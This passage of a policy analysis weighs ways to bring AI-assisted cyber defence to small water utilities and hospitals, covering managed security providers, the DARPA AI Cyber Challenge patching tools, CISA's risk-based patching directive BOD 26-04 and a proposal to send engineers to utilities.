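Texas runs a shared scheme, the Managed Security Services Program, which the Texas Water Development Board's *Cybersecurity Resources* lists as a source of help for public bodies. OpenAI's partners have put its security models into more than 35 products and services, so some organisations could get AI help through a provider they already use.

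Equipment makers are especially important for water plants because they control the code in pumps and valves. Corman (2026), who founded the infrastructure campaign UnDisruptable27, complained to a House committee in May that Project Glasswing included no makers of industrial control systems. It is unclear whether any of the organisations that joined from June onwards make such systems.

Relying on intermediaries also concentrates risk. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. An intruder who takes over a monitoring firm may be able to reach all its clients. If the firm loses access to its AI model, as Anthropic's customers did in June, every client loses that protection at once.

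A provider can limit the damage by testing updates on a few clients first and by giving its AI agents no more access than they need. Clients should keep their own backups and know how to run without the provider, particularly if the service is free for only six months. For a plant with four employees, the added risk is probably worth taking, because the realistic alternative is that nobody watches the network.

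### Tools that also write the patch

Some programmes try to reduce the work that follows the discovery of a flaw. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 projects derived from real open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 in model credits. A patch could earn up to six points and proof of a flaw only two, because a working patch saves a maintainer more time.

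DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. These totals combine seven systems, so a defender who used only one might do considerably worse. The scored projects also came with ready-made programs for feeding them test inputs, which an old county payroll system is unlikely to have.

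The organisers wanted other defenders to use the systems, so the teams published their code. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, usually in a way that made the useful parts hard to separate. The systems were also designed for a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. The winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines.

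Chin and colleagues built a common platform that runs on a user's own computers and caps spending on AI models. They moved Atlantis to it and found ten new bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them severe. Most of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build Atlantis, so an outsider might have found the move harder.

Another finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary by daily.dev. OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, now hosts both FuzzingBrain and the new platform. The challenge therefore produced tools that work on real software, but only after a lot of extra engineering. Software maintainers can use these tools directly, while a water utility will benefit only if its suppliers use them.

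ARPA-H's UPGRADE programme also aims to make repairs easier for hospitals. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, it brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff to build tools that find and patch flaws automatically. One team is building a digital twin, a software copy of a hospital's systems where staff could test patches without risking patients' care. That would address one of the hardest steps, but Ee and Kraprayoon report no results.

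### A duty to fix the worst flaws first

Instead of giving agencies a new tool, CISA (2026) changed what they must do. Its directive of 10 June, BOD 26-04, orders federal civilian agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone less dangerous ones. CyberScoop lists four criteria:

- The affected system is exposed to the public internet.
- An attacker can automate the whole attack.
- The attack gives control of the system.
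- Attackers are already using the flaw.

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). They had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to prepare for the new deadlines, so it is too early to judge whether they meet them. A 2021 directive made agencies report whether they had fixed flaws that attackers were using, but didn't penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. CISA could show whether the new rule works by publishing the share of three-day fixes that each agency completes on time.

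The rule should save some work, because staff no longer have to treat every patch as urgent. It also gives managers a reason to approve downtime quickly. But an agency that is short of staff may still struggle to meet the deadline.

The directive doesn't bind local governments or companies, although CISA has encouraged them to adopt similar policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Extending such duties can be difficult. When the Biden administration tried to require security audits of water systems, some Republican-led states challenged the rule in court and the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew it.

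### Send engineers, or pay for basic controls?

Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, an earlier memo that Ee co-wrote, had already asked for grants, training and free security services. The newer proposal has three parts:

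1. **Choose whom to help first.** The government would favour energy, water, transport and communications, especially systems that take a long time to restore. It would also favour companies and open-source projects that many others depend on.
2. **Turn models into usable tools.** National laboratories would provide digital twins of control systems, AI developers would supply models, and operators would report what works. Governments could fund the tools directly or promise to buy those that meet a set standard.
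3. **Get the tools installed.** Engineers would work alongside hospital or utility staff. A national service scheme could train more of them.

The proposal addresses the obstacles that free credits don't remove, but Ee and Kraprayoon don't estimate its cost. As a rough illustration, if an engineer costs $200,000 a year and visits 25 utilities in that time, spending two weeks at each, visiting all 45,000 or so small water systems once would take 1,800 engineer-years and cost $360 million. That is more than the $300 million a year that state and local associations want for all their federal cybersecurity grants. Visiting the most important tenth would cost $36 million.

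That is $8,000 per visit, not including new equipment or later maintenance. New York, by comparison, has announced grants of $50,000 for security assessments and $100,000 for upgrades at water utilities, according to Water Online (2026).

Speed is another problem. Ee and Kraprayoon designed the plan to use the head start that restricted models give defenders, but much of that head start disappeared when an open-weight model matched Mythos 5. The AI Cyber Challenge's tools took more than two years to build and adapt. In about the same time, DEF CON Franklin went from working with six utilities to receiving about 100 enquiries. A programme started now would mostly help defenders prepare for later models.

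Spending the same money on basic controls might protect a small utility sooner. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reported that CISA saw malicious activity aimed at more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July 2026. The most common way in was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. An engineer can take such a controller off the public internet without a frontier model.

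Training alone is unlikely to be enough. A two-year pilot with 200 small and medium-sized utilities improved security, but its organisers concluded that training had to come with adequate support, according to CSO Online's *Water utilities strengthen cybersecurity through cooperation* (2026).

One of Ee and Kraprayoon's engineers could both secure the modem and install the AI tool, so using these engineers need not come at the expense of basic controls. A small utility should secure the modem first. The case for spending on frontier AI is stronger at the company that makes the controller, because fixing one flaw there can protect thousands of utilities.
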